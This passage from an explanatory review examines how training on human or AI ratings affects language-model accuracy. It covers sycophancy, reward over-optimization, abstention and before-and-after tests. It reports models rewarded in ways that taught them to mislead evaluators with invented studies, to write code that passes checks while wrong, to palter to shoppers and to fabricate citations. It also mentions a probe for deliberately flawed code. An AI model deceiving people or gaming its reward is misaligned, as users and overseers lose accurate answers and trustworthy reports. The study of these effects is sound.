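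The exact solution was worse at predicting how far the model would move. When Wang and colleagues varied the penalty, the early response didn't depend on it, and the later response levelled off at about half of what the solution implies. Their standard penalty of 0.005 corresponds to a pressure of about 90 in the units of the worked example. At that pressure, the exact solution would make practically every answer agree with the user. Percentages calculated from the formula therefore illustrate the mechanism rather than predict how a particular model will behave.

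Forecasts also become less accurate as the model changes. The researchers used the same method to predict which edits would most widen the gap between the trained reward and the score from two stronger reward models. The predicted ranking was nearly right for the first 30 steps, with a rank correlation of 0.94. By step 200 the order had reversed for the artificial edits, though the prediction still held for three ordinary upgrades of the reward model. This fits the theory, in which a trait's growth at any moment depends on the covariance among the answers the model is giving then.

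### A penalty on agreement

If a reward gap causes the increase, a developer can try to remove the gap. Shapira and colleagues looked for the model closest to the ordinary RLHF result, measured by KL divergence, among all those that agree with false beliefs no more often than the starting model. They prove that there is exactly one, and that standard training produces it if the developer subtracts a fixed amount from the reward of every agreeing answer to a prompt that contains a false belief. The amount is

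$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

In the worked example this is 0.5 at any pressure, equal to the gap between the groups, so agreement stays at 30%. The penalty doesn't make the model more accurate than it was at the start. It also leaves the proportions within each group the same as under ordinary training, so the model can still learn to write clearer corrections.

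A separate penalty for each prompt would take too much computation in practice, so the paper also derives a single penalty for all such prompts. This penalty keeps the average rate of agreement from rising, though the rate can still rise on individual prompts.

The penalty remains a theoretical result, because the researchers didn't train a model with it. They cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy in best-of-N selection by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward. Neither study showed that the smallest sufficient penalty preserves more of the benefits of RLHF than a cruder one. A developer would also need to know which prompts contain false beliefs and be able to detect agreement reliably. Agreement can be implicit, for example when an answer mentions only the facts that suit the user. Training against a faulty detector could teach the model to agree in ways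 the detector misses.

### Over-optimization and Goodhart's law

Amplified sycophancy is an example of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." When training over-optimizes a reward, the trained reward keeps rising while the quality it should measure falls. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example with three possible answers whose true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. A faulty reward, based partly on something irrelevant, scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The reward looks sound at first because the worst answer is rare and, of the two common answers, the better one gets a higher score. But the worst answer has the highest score of all, so training makes it more common relative to the others. If it starts out a fiftieth as common as the best answer, it overtakes the best answer at an optimization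 pressure of about 196.

The 2022 experiments by Gao and colleagues gave the problem its standard measurements. For reinforcement learning, the gain in gold score followed

$$R = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

where $d$ is again the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gain peaks and then falls back to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak, compared with twice for best-of-n selection. The researchers had chosen the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

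"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" distinguishes four ways in which a measure can fail as a target. High scores may partly reflect luck. The link between score and quality may hold for ordinary answers but fail for extreme ones, which the researchers think explains most of the fall in their curves. A trait such as length may accompany quality without causing it. A capable model might also deliberately manipulate the measure, though the researchers considered their own models too weak for that. Adding a KL penalty made training settle earlier, much like stopping sooner, but didn't improve the best gold score for a given distance from the starting model. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

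Because a model stood in for the raters, these curves leave out any bias in human ratings, such as a preference for agreement. Later studies also found over-optimization in other set-ups. DPO trains no separate reward model, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods when GPT-4 judges quality. Correcting for length didn't stop quality from declining. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the decline can begin before the first pass through the training data is complete.

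This amplification also occurs without human ratings. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions using an AI judge that applied lists of criteria. A stronger AI judge marked the answers separately. On the medical test, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. Leaving out a random 30 to 50% of the criteria at each step reduced the decline. With half the criteria left out, the stronger judge's score on the science test fell 16 points from its peak instead of about 21.

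Quality does not always rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites work by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) in which quality can also improve throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. The 2026 paper also points out that a reward that is wrong by the same amount for every answer does no harm, because it still ranks the answers correctly. This agrees with the covariance result that an error in the reward matters if it is larger for some kinds of answer than for others.

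To keep training within safe limits, Aouad and colleagues propose that the allowed KL divergence should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A lower limit would leave information in the ratings unused, and a higher one would risk over-optimization. Their analysis covers reweighted samples from a fixed model, and they leave tests with human raters and actual training to future work.

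KL divergence is also an imperfect measure of harm. Gao and colleagues warned that a very small but well-aimed change could substantially alter a model's behaviour. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a possible example from legal reasoning, though its proxy reward was not a model of human preferences. Between steps 15 and 45 of training, accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%, although the KL divergence was still below 0.01. By the end of training, 141 answers on a larger set of 320 questions had changed from right to wrong, and four had changed from wrong to right. The answers had also become 86 words longer on average, with more citations and legal jargon.

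## Testing whether answers become more correct

Training with a reward that favours confidence or agreement doesn't necessarily make a model less accurate overall. It also teaches the model to address the user's question and to stop repeating some popular misconceptions, which can make more of its answers correct. Testing the model before and after training can show which effect is larger.

### How to run a before-and-after test

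The test compares checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. To isolate the effect of human ratings, it must compare a checkpoint from just before the model trains on them with one from just after. Developers of open models often publish only the base model and the finished chat model, so comparing them shows the combined effect of all the tuning stages.

Both checkpoints should answer the same questions in the same prompt format. This is difficult because a base model may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. Testers usually show it a few solved examples first to prevent this. In *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty*, Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2026) also asked models to end each answer with a curly bracket, since base models often kept writing after the answer.

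Developers train chat models on conversations with special markers around each turn, and removing the markers can change the results. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a tuned version of Mistral-7B gave 1,630 wrong answers with high confidence in its chat format, but 864 in the plain format used for the base model. If no single format is fair to both the base and tuned models, the tester can try several and report all the results.

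The tester then compares each answer with a trusted one and counts it as right, wrong or an abstention. Automatic text matching is quick, but it can reject a correct answer that is worded unexpectedly. A language model can act as the judge, but the score chosen as the threshold affects the error rate. Chaduvula and colleagues, who train models on factuality labels, had GPT-4o-mini score answers from 0 to 10 and counted any score below 5 as a hallucination. Before seeing the results, the tester should also set a rule for counting hedged answers such as "probably 1887, but I'm not sure".

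### An example with 100 questions

Suppose a model answers the same 100 questions before and after training on human ratings:

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy | Errors among attempted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50 | 20 | 30 | 50% | 20 of 70 (29%) |
| After | 55 | 43 | 2 | 55% | 43 of 98 (44%) |

Accuracy rises by five points, so a report that gave only accuracy would show an improvement. But the answers a user receives are now much more likely to be wrong. A third measure, the share of wrong answers among all questions the model did not answer correctly, rises from 40% (20 of 50) to 96% (43 of 45). "Hallucination rate" could refer to any of these error measures, so readers need to check which denominator was used.

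Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. After training, the model gives five more right answers and 23 more wrong ones. If declining to answer does neither good nor harm, the change is worthwhile only when a right answer does at least 4.6 times as much good as a wrong answer does harm. That may be true for someone collecting ideas to check later, but probably not for someone looking up a drug dose.

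The totals don't show what happened to individual questions. If the 70 answers from before stayed the same, the model attempted 28 new questions and got only five of them right. But it could also have stopped getting ten questions right and started getting 15 others right. Comparing the results question by question lets the tester tell these cases apart and helps in judging whether a difference is due to chance. Even if only five questions changed between right and not right, all for the better, luck alone would make all five change in the same direction about one time in 16. A hundred questions are therefore too few to establish the gain in accuracy, although the fall in abstentions is clear.

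A multiple-choice test would miss most of this change. It usually doesn't let the model abstain, so it measures whether the model can pick out the right answer but not whether it would have attempted the question.

### InstructGPT's results by stage

OpenAI's 2022 experiment is old, but it tested the model at several stages of training. On requests that came with a text to work from, such as summaries, contractors found made-up information in 41% of outputs from GPT-3, the base model, and 21% of outputs from InstructGPT, which had been through both supervised fine-tuning on example answers and RLHF. The breakdown by stage in Ouyang and colleagues shows that outputs contained less made-up information after supervised fine-tuning alone than after the full procedure. The improvement therefore came from the example answers, and RLHF reversed part of it.

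The results were different on TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. A specially trained model judged the answers, and Ouyang and colleagues report what share were true and what share were both true and informative. The difference is the share that were true but uninformative, such as "I have no comment", which roughly measures how often the model abstained. The table shows the results for the largest models, with 175 billion parameters.

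| Prompt | Model | True and informative | True but uninformative | Not true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example questions and answers | GPT-3 | 25.1% | 3.3% | 71.6% |
| | Supervised fine-tuning | 27.1% | 24.4% | 48.5% |
| | RLHF | 75.2% | 0.3% | 24.5% |
| | RLHF with pretraining text | 68.9% | 2.3% | 28.8% |
| The same, with an instruction to abstain unless certain | GPT-3 | 24.2% | 19.6% | 56.2% |
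| | Supervised fine-tuning | 20.6% | 64.6% | 14.8% |
| | RLHF | 58.8% | 35.6% | 5.6% |
| | RLHF with pretraining text | 31.5% | 29.5% | 39.0% |

The researchers call the last model in each group InstructGPT. During its reinforcement learning, they kept training it to predict ordinary text, to protect its other abilities.

With the first prompt, both RLHF models gave far more true and informative answers than the supervised fine-tuned model, and far fewer false ones. With the second prompt, InstructGPT changed in much the same way as the model in the worked example. It gave about 11 more true and informative answers per hundred questions than the supervised fine-tuned model, but also 24 more false ones. The version without pretraining text gave the fewest false answers of all.

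A third prompt kept the instruction to abstain but left out the example questions. With this prompt, InstructGPT gave false answers 18.5% of the time, compared with 33.5% for the fine-tuned model. A tester who used only one of these prompts could conclude that RLHF had made InstructGPT more truthful than supervised fine-tuning alone, or less truthful, depending on the prompt.

Some TruthfulQA questions were chosen because GPT-3 got them wrong, which puts the base model at a disadvantage, but the improvement was only a couple of points smaller on the other questions. Comparing the fine-tuned model with the RLHF models comes close to isolating the effect of the rating stage, but there are two other differences. The fine-tuned model went through the example answers 16 times, while the RLHF runs started from a version that had gone through them twice, with some pretraining text mixed in. Human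 ratings had also already influenced the fine-tuned model, because the researchers used the reward model to choose its final version.

Ouyang and colleagues mixed in the pretraining text because RLHF without it lowered scores on several standard tests, an effect they call an "alignment tax". SQuAD 2.0, for example, contains questions about a supplied passage, some of which the passage doesn't answer. Without solved examples in the prompt, the largest model's score fell from 64.3 for GPT-3 to 57.7 after supervised fine-tuning and 43.7 after RLHF. Mixing in pretraining text raised it to 59.9. The score measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer, so a correct but wordier reply also loses points. Some of the fall may therefore reflect a change of style.

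In tests with the smallest model, the researchers raised the KL penalty, which discourages drift from the starting model, to 100 times its usual value, but scores on reading tests still didn't recover. Adding pretraining text to the training did restore them. But on TruthfulQA, the largest model did better without the pretraining text when the prompt included example questions, so protecting reading accuracy may have reduced truthfulness.

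### Smaller models trained on public ratings

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, found the opposite result on the same 817 questions. They tuned three Pythia models, with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama-7B on about 100,000 preference pairs from a public dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, collected by the AI developer Anthropic. They tested each model before tuning, after supervised fine-tuning, after PPO and after DPO. PPO and DPO started from the same fine-tuned model, so the design separates the stages more cleanly than OpenAI's did.

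Accuracy fell by 25% on average across the four models and the two methods. This appears to be a relative change, so a model that had answered 40% of questions correctly would drop to 30%. The same paper's 31% improvement on an ethics test is also relative, since the error rate fell from 56.8% to about 39%. The researchers plot the accuracy at each stage without printing the numbers, but they write that supervised fine-tuning caused most of the fall.

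Most of the damage therefore came before the models learned from comparisons. But human ratings had already influenced fine-tuning, because the models learned to imitate the answer that raters preferred in each pair. A language model had written those answers, and the raters had not chosen them for accuracy alone. Li and colleagues give an example of a pair that probably harmed truthfulness. The user asks for the best-selling candy in the United States, and neither answer names a candy.

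John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a 2023 talk that imitation can also teach a model to invent facts, even when the example answers are correct. If an example answer contains a fact the model hasn't learned, training rewards the model for stating something it has no basis for. The model may then learn to give specific answers in general, whether or not it has learned the relevant facts. The people who write the examples can't easily avoid this, because they don't know which facts the model has learned.

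The two studies differ in several ways that could explain their opposite results. OpenAI's models wrote their own answers, while Li and colleagues asked models to choose the correct answer from four or five options and repeat it. A model that replied in its own words could lose marks on Li's test even if it knew the answer. This was a small problem before tuning, when the models repeated one of the options 92% to 100% of the time.

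The ratings differed too. OpenAI gave its contractors detailed instructions to consider truthfulness, although helpfulness came first when they labelled training data. The public dataset was a general collection of preferences. Model size may also matter. In human evaluations at OpenAI, the smallest InstructGPT model (1.3 billion parameters) was slightly less truthful than GPT-3 at the same size, while larger InstructGPT models were more truthful than their GPT-3 counterparts. Li and colleagues expect their results to hold for larger models, but they tested none above seven billion parameters.

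### Fewer abstentions and more wrong answers

Neither study was designed mainly to measure how tuning changes abstention. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) counted abstentions separately in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*. They tested 32 models: ten from OpenAI's GPT series, ten from Meta's LLaMA series and twelve from BLOOM, an open research project. The models added numbers, solved anagrams, named cities near other cities, answered science questions and rearranged information such as schedules. The researchers wrote 15 prompts for each kind of task so that the results wouldn't depend on one wording.

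The tuned models gave more correct answers than the untuned ones, and changes in wording affected them less. But they also avoided fewer questions and gave more wrong answers. The same happens in the worked example, where most of the questions the model stops avoiding get wrong answers.

The researchers counted an output as avoidance if the model declined to answer, explained why it couldn't, or produced something that wasn't an answer. For example, a base model that continues "Add 3913 and 92" with another arithmetic exercise is counted as avoiding the question. Such an output is unlikely to mislead anyone, but it doesn't show that the model had identified the question as beyond its ability. Some of the fall in avoidance therefore occurred because tuned models had learned to respond to questions, as their developers wanted.

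Still, a user is worse off when a believable wrong answer replaces useless text. Zhou and colleagues argue that developers encouraged this by building models that are "never evasive". They also found that models made errors on easy questions, not only on the hard ones where a careful user might expect them. They estimated each question's difficulty from how often people would expect to fail at it. Accuracy fell as difficulty rose, but no group of models had a range of easy questions on which it was fully reliable. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly at medium and high difficulty. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy on the easiest questions, after a correction for guessing on the science questions.

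The study compares whole tuning procedures, which varied widely. The tuned BLOOM models learned from a mixture of many language tasks and used no human ratings, so ratings can't explain how they differ from their untuned versions. Early tuned GPT models imitated human-written examples and highly rated model outputs, later ones went through RLHF, and GPT-4 added rule-based rewards and moderation. The tuned LLaMA models combined RLHF with several kinds of safety training. The study pairs only nine tuned models with their own untuned versions, six from BLOOM and three from LLaMA. In the GPT series, other differences between generations may also have affected the results.

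All the models date from 2023 or earlier. The study is good evidence that the combinations of tuning methods used then led models to avoid fewer questions and get more wrong, but it doesn't show how large the effect is in current systems.

### Factual recall after tuning

More recent comparisons of base and tuned models give little sign that tuning adds factual knowledge. Moore and colleagues compared 15 pairs from the LLaMA, Mistral, Gemma and Falcon families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters. Larger models generally answered more questions correctly, but tuned models had no consistent advantage over their base versions on three multiple-choice tests: one with more than 14,000 questions from many academic subjects, one of reading comprehension, and one of general knowledge.

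The general-knowledge test also had an open-ended version, with the same questions but no answer options. On that version, the tuned models did significantly worse than their base models (p = 0.017). Two people marked every answer by hand and a third settled their disagreements, so the result doesn't depend on automatic text matching. Because both versions used the same questions, the tuned models may still have stored the facts but produced them less often without options to choose from.

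This test has only about 420 questions, and the researchers made several comparisons. If the p-value isn't already corrected for that, a strict correction for four comparisons would require a value below 0.0125. The reported effect size of 0.67 is large, but it measures how consistently the tuned models did worse, not how many more questions they got wrong. The researchers also prompted models to answer immediately, in as few words as possible, so a chat model that does better when it first works through a problem couldn't do that.

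Huang and colleagues found a larger and more consistent fall using 22,267 factual questions, many about obscure people, places and works. Each model answered from memory.

| Model | Base accuracy | Tuned accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52.3% | 41.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.9% | 37.9% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 55.3% | 45.6% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 57.7% | 47.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 51.0% | 43.4% |

The tuned models lost between 7.6 and 10.7 percentage points of accuracy and were much more often confident when wrong. But the accuracy figures combine wrong answers with abstentions, because the researchers counted every answer that didn't contain an accepted name as incorrect. A tuned model that said "I don't know" more often than its base model would lose accuracy in this test without stating anything false. Separate counts would show how much of the fall came from new errors and how much from abstentions.

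Both studies compare a base model with a finished product, so neither isolates the effect of human ratings. For example, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, Alibaba trained small models such as Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B to imitate larger Qwen3 models, which had learned from several kinds of reward. Any influence of human ratings reached the small models indirectly, and the comparison can't separate it from the other effects of tuning. The studies do show that a combination of tuning methods can make a model easier to use without improving its recall of facts, and may even worsen it.

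### Why current error rates can't be credited to ratings

Developers publish documents called system cards with many new models, and independent groups run their own tests. A user can learn from these sources how often a finished model gives wrong answers and how often it abstains. But they cover only the finished model, so they can't show what training on human ratings changed.

Comparing a new model with its predecessor doesn't isolate the effect of human feedback. The new model may have learned from more text, have more parameters, or spend longer working through a question. It may search the web, so the test partly measures the search engine. The developer may have given it hidden instructions to be more cautious, or changed the example answers, the verifiable rewards and the AI judges along with the human ratings. If the next version of the model in the worked example gave 20 wrong answers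 instead of 43, any of these changes could be responsible.

The test questions also have a large effect on the error rate. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) found that 61.9% of Qwen3-8B's claims in long answers were incorrect, as were 60.6% of its answers to short factual questions. Qwen3-8B is a small model and the tests were demanding, so these rates don't predict how often a leading commercial system makes mistakes in everyday use. None of the comparisons described here includes the leading commercial models of 2026, so the results can't show how much human ratings raised or lowered those models' accuracy.

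The same paper comes closer to isolating the effect of a reward by comparing one model before and after extra training. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to earn high scores from a language model that judged the general quality of its answers. The share of incorrect claims in its long answers rose from 61.9% to 65.4%. This is a small effect, and the reward came from an AI judge instead of human raters. The result therefore shows that rewarding general quality can reduce accuracy, but not that human ratings would have reduced it by the same amount.

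## Testing whether wrong answers become harder to detect

A model that gives as many wrong answers after training as before is still less safe to use if people catch fewer of them. To detect this, testers need both an answer key and people's judgments of the answers, because scoring with the key alone counts an obvious blunder and a persuasive error the same way.

### The four measures

In such a test, evaluators accept or reject a model's answers from before and after training, without knowing which version wrote them. Wen and colleagues compare the two versions on correctness, false positive rate, human approval and evaluation error. Human approval is the share of all answers that evaluators accept. Evaluation error is the share they misjudge, either by accepting a wrong answer or by rejecting a right one.

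Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right, and evaluators accept 40 of its right answers and 20 of its wrong ones. Approval is 60%. The evaluators misjudge 30 answers (10 right and 20 wrong), so evaluation error is 30%, and the false positive rate is 20 out of 50, or 40%. After training, the model still gets 50 right and evaluators still accept 40 of those, but they now accept 30 of the wrong ones. Approval rises to 70%, and a developer who measured only approval would report that the model had improved. But evaluation error also rises, to 40%, and the false positive rate rises to 60%.

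The false positive rate can also rise without any answer becoming more persuasive. If training removes a model's obvious mistakes, the subtle ones remain, and evaluators will accept a larger share of its wrong answers. Wen and colleagues therefore calculated the rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

### An experiment with human evaluators

Wen and colleagues presented their results at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. They used two tasks, each with a different model. Llama 2 answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. DeepSeek-Coder wrote programs to solve problems. Both models had about seven billion parameters and were trained with supervised fine-tuning, then PPO.

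The researchers used two reward models to train the reading model. The general one was trained on about 39,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, and the task-specific one was trained on people's judgments of arguments about these passages. For programming, they used the two-test check described earlier as the reward.

The evaluators were ten engineering and computer science students who knew Python and 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. Wen and colleagues had hired more people but dropped those who did badly in a practice round, including some who accepted whatever argument the model generated. Evaluators had three minutes for each reading answer, with the passage in front of them, and ten minutes for each program, which they could run on their own tests. They earned more for correct verdicts. They also stated their confidence that each answer was right, and the researchers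 counted anything above 50% as approval.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluation error | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

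Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. With the general reward model, evaluators would have accepted about 23 of every 50 wrong answers before RLHF and about 35 after it. For programs, the number rose from about 15 to 24. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators misjudged more than half of the answers, which is worse than random guessing.

With the general reward model, almost all of the increase in approval went to wrong answers. Approval plus evaluation error, minus correctness, equals twice the share of all answers that are both wrong and accepted. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that discusses the experiment, reports that correctness fell by 1.8 points with this model. The share of wrong, accepted answers therefore rose by (9.4 + 7.4 + 1.8)/2, or 9.3 points, while approval overall rose by 9.4 points.

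The false positive rates are less precise than they look because each rests on roughly 100 questions. The researchers sampled 250 questions per task, 200 of which were deliberately balanced between questions that both models got right and questions that both got wrong. A rise of 18 to 24 points is still hard to attribute to chance, and between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the set-up, made more errors on the trained model's answers. Evaluators put at least as much effort into checking those answers. On the reading task, they used their full three minutes for both models. On the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

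As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward and had people judge the answers to 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, approval rose only a little or fell, and the false positive rate rose far less than it had under the faulty reward. On the reading task, evaluators often marked these answers "unsure" because the training had not rewarded convincing explanations. The comparison suggests that the persuasive errors came from the faulty reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

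### How the wrong answers persuaded people

The evaluators gave reasons for their verdicts, which showed what had convinced them. Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the untrained version's inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. To support a wrong answer about open-access publishing, the trained model invented economic studies with named researchers and figures in millions of dollars, and an evaluator cited those figures as the reason for agreeing. In other cases the model quoted real sentences from the passage that seemed to support the wrong option, which could mislead even an evaluator who checked the quotation.

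The trained model also argued more consistently. Before RLHF, it might begin by defending option A and end by defending option B, which made the error easy to notice. Afterwards it defended one option throughout, and its faulty reasoning about causes was harder to spot. Raters are known to prefer assertive answers, which would make such arguments more persuasive.

On programming tasks, the model's incorrect programs before RLHF typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. After RLHF, its incorrect programs could pass all of the evaluator's three to five tests, even though those tests were not used in training. In one pair, the evaluator caught the error in the earlier model's program, which passed 58.3% of the full set of tests, but not in the trained model's, which passed only 26.8%. The earlier model's program was divided into clear parts, and the error was visible in one of them.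 The trained model's program had nested loops and no helper functions, so the evaluator relied on tests, which the program passed. The trained model's programs also had fewer of the mistakes that experienced readers look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

An automatic detector didn't reliably catch the errors that evaluators missed. Other researchers had built a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to detect a model deliberately trained to insert flaws into code. The probe worked almost perfectly on that model, but an improved version did little better than guessing on the model trained in this study.

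### What the reading model could not see

For *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the experiment's code and re-ran part of it. They agree that training on human approval can reward misleading people, but they object that Wen and colleagues claimed to have observed this in a standard training procedure, while the code implements an unusual one.

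In the reading task, both reward models received the question, the two options and the argument, but not the passage. So they could score how convincing the argument sounded but could not check it. An appendix table in the original paper lists the reward model's inputs without the passage, but the paper doesn't discuss the omission.

The model in training also received little of the passage, because the code cut each story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions and asked whether the shortened one still contained enough to settle the question. GPT-4o answered no in roughly 87% of cases. When they repeated the original training, the model ended up giving the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The published starting model already chose B in 88.5% of cases. If the right answers are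 evenly divided between A and B, a model that always picks one letter scores about 50% however good its arguments are. The flat correctness in this experiment is therefore weak evidence of how RLHF affects a model that can find the answer.

Chandna and colleagues then gave the whole story to both the reward model and the model in training. This required a model that could take longer texts, so they switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and they also had it reason before answering. With the general reward model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%. The reward used in training now increased along with accuracy.

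They also ran a control that kept the newer model and the new prompts but brought back the shortened stories. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which confirms that access to the story made a large difference. But the original pattern, in which reward rose while accuracy fell, did not return. Changing the model or prompts was therefore enough to remove it, which doesn't fit Chandna and colleagues' statement that the missing text fully explained the pattern. Their test is also narrower than the original claim, because wrong answers can become more convincing while accuracy stays level. Only human evaluators can show whether that happened, and Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study.

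Chandna and colleagues re-ran only one of the three set-ups. They expect the task-specific reward model to have the same faults, because it never saw the story either. In programming, they found that about a third of the problem descriptions were cut off at the end because they were too long, and that the model could write at most 384 tokens. The token limit on programs may have encouraged dense code, which would partly explain why evaluators found it hard to read. Chandna and colleagues would still be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect in programming.

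### The reply, and what survives

According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers regard the flaws in the reward models as part of the design. Real raters can't check every answer against a long article in a few minutes, so a reward model without the article stands in for their limited checking. They also replied that common training software cuts long texts short, and that many companies can't afford to train on full ones. They still call the result unintended, in the sense that they never rewarded or prompted the model to deceive anyone.

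The reply is stronger for the reward model than for the model in training. Raters often do judge answers without looking anything up, as the low rates at which crowdworkers notice factual errors suggest. But a rater who looks up even one quotation in ten will sometimes catch an invented one, so training would still discourage inventing them. The reward models here couldn't look anything up. The people whose judgments trained the task-specific reward model also had no time limit, so their ratings don't represent hurried checking well. Hiding most of the passage from the model that must answer is harder to defend, because it removes the honest way to earn a reward. Users do sometimes ask about a document that the model can't open, which is a similar situation, but a developer would usually try to keep such cases out of the training data.

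The human results hold despite the critique. People who had the passage in front of them accepted many more wrong answers from the trained model, which shows that a model rewarded by a judge that can't check facts learns arguments that also persuade people who can check some of them. The critique affects the programming result least, although the reward there came from unit tests chosen to resemble human checking, not from ratings. The experiment doesn't establish that RLHF leaves correctness unchanged when the judge has adequate information, or that the false positive rate would rise by close to 24 points in a commercial system.

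### Indifference to the truth

A model may make a persuasive but wrong claim because it has the facts wrong, or because its claims no longer depend on what it has been told. The evaluators' verdicts don't show which is the case. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that can distinguish the two. The title takes the term "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech produced without regard to whether it is true.

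In an online shop, a customer who sees only prices asks an assistant for a product with a particular feature. The assistant has a table of each product's features. The researchers changed one entry in the table for the cheapest product, so that it had the feature, lacked it, or had no information listed. A language model then classified the assistant's claims across 3,600 scenarios. The figures below give the share of replies in which Llama 3, with eight billion parameters, claimed the feature was present.

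| What the assistant's table showed | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Where the table had no entry, the share of replies that gave no definite answer fell from 62.3% to 9.7%. A smaller Llama 2 model changed similarly. One customer asked for a television with an OLED screen, but the table didn't give the screen type. Before training, the model told the customer this. After training, it replied that two of the televisions could offer deeper blacks and more vibrant colours. The customer can't detect this before buying, whereas the evaluators in the reading task could at least search the passage.

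To measure indifference, the researchers compared the model's claims with its "internal belief", the probability $p$ it gives a statement when asked about it as a multiple-choice question. With $y = 1$ when the model claims the statement is true and $y = 0$ when it claims the statement is false, their Bullshit Index is

$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r(p,y)|, \qquad r = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_0}{\sigma_p}\sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

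Here $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the model's average beliefs for the statements it claims are true and false, $\sigma_p$ is the standard deviation of all its beliefs, and $q$ is the share of statements it claims are true. If a model claims that half of the statements are true, with an average belief of 0.8 for those and 0.3 for the rest, and the standard deviation is 0.3, then $r$ is 0.83 and the index is 0.17. If its beliefs stay the same but it claims that 80% of the statements are true, with average beliefs of 0.58 and 0.45, the index rises to 0.83. A model that always claimed the opposite of its belief would score near 0, as an honest one does, because its claims would still depend on its beliefs, but its $r$ would be negative.

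After training, the index was 0.285 higher. Liang and colleagues attribute the rise more to the model no longer reporting what its table showed than to confusion about the products. Their conclusion relies on treating a multiple-choice answer as a belief, which is convenient but disputable.

The training also made replies misleading in ways that a check for false statements would miss. Paltering, the use of true statements to create a false impression, increased by 57.8% and became the most harmful of the four behaviors the researchers tracked. They scored each purchase from −1, for a product that didn't meet the customer's need, up to 1, for the cheapest one that did. Paltering was associated with a score 0.49 lower before training and 0.89 lower afterwards. The increases were only 4% to 10% on a broader set of assistant tasks and on political questions.

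These habits are hard to label, and an AI judge labeled them. In two checks with 1,200 and 300 participants, people agreed with one another only slightly more than they would by chance. The AI judge matched the majority verdict in 70% to 90% of cases, and in all cases where at least 80% of participants agreed.

The feedback used to train these models came from a language model simulating customers, not from people. An earlier paper, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), explains that Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters played the customer and chose between pairs of conversations, producing 10,000 training comparisons for each task. The researchers call the method RLHF, but simulated raters can differ sharply from real ones, as they did in the experiment on admissions of ignorance. The study does show cause and effect within the simulation. Satisfaction rose during training while the customers'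 real benefit fell below zero. When the simulated customer instead learned how the purchase had turned out before giving feedback, both rose. Feedback given before anyone could check a claim was therefore enough to teach the model to make false ones.

### Invented citations

A made-up reference looks real until someone looks it up, so exposing it takes some effort. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, compared base models with tuned versions on 900 questions about American case law, medicine and computing-related science. The tuning covered supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. Fabrication rose from 4.8% in the base models to 56.7% in the tuned ones.

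Asking for citations sharply raised the fabrication rate in the tuned models. It lowered the rate in the first three base models but raised it in a fourth that Naboulsi added later. Across the original twelve models, the effect of asking for citations differed by 47.8 points between tuned and base versions. Asking for a longer answer without mentioning citations had a smaller effect, so length alone doesn't explain the result.

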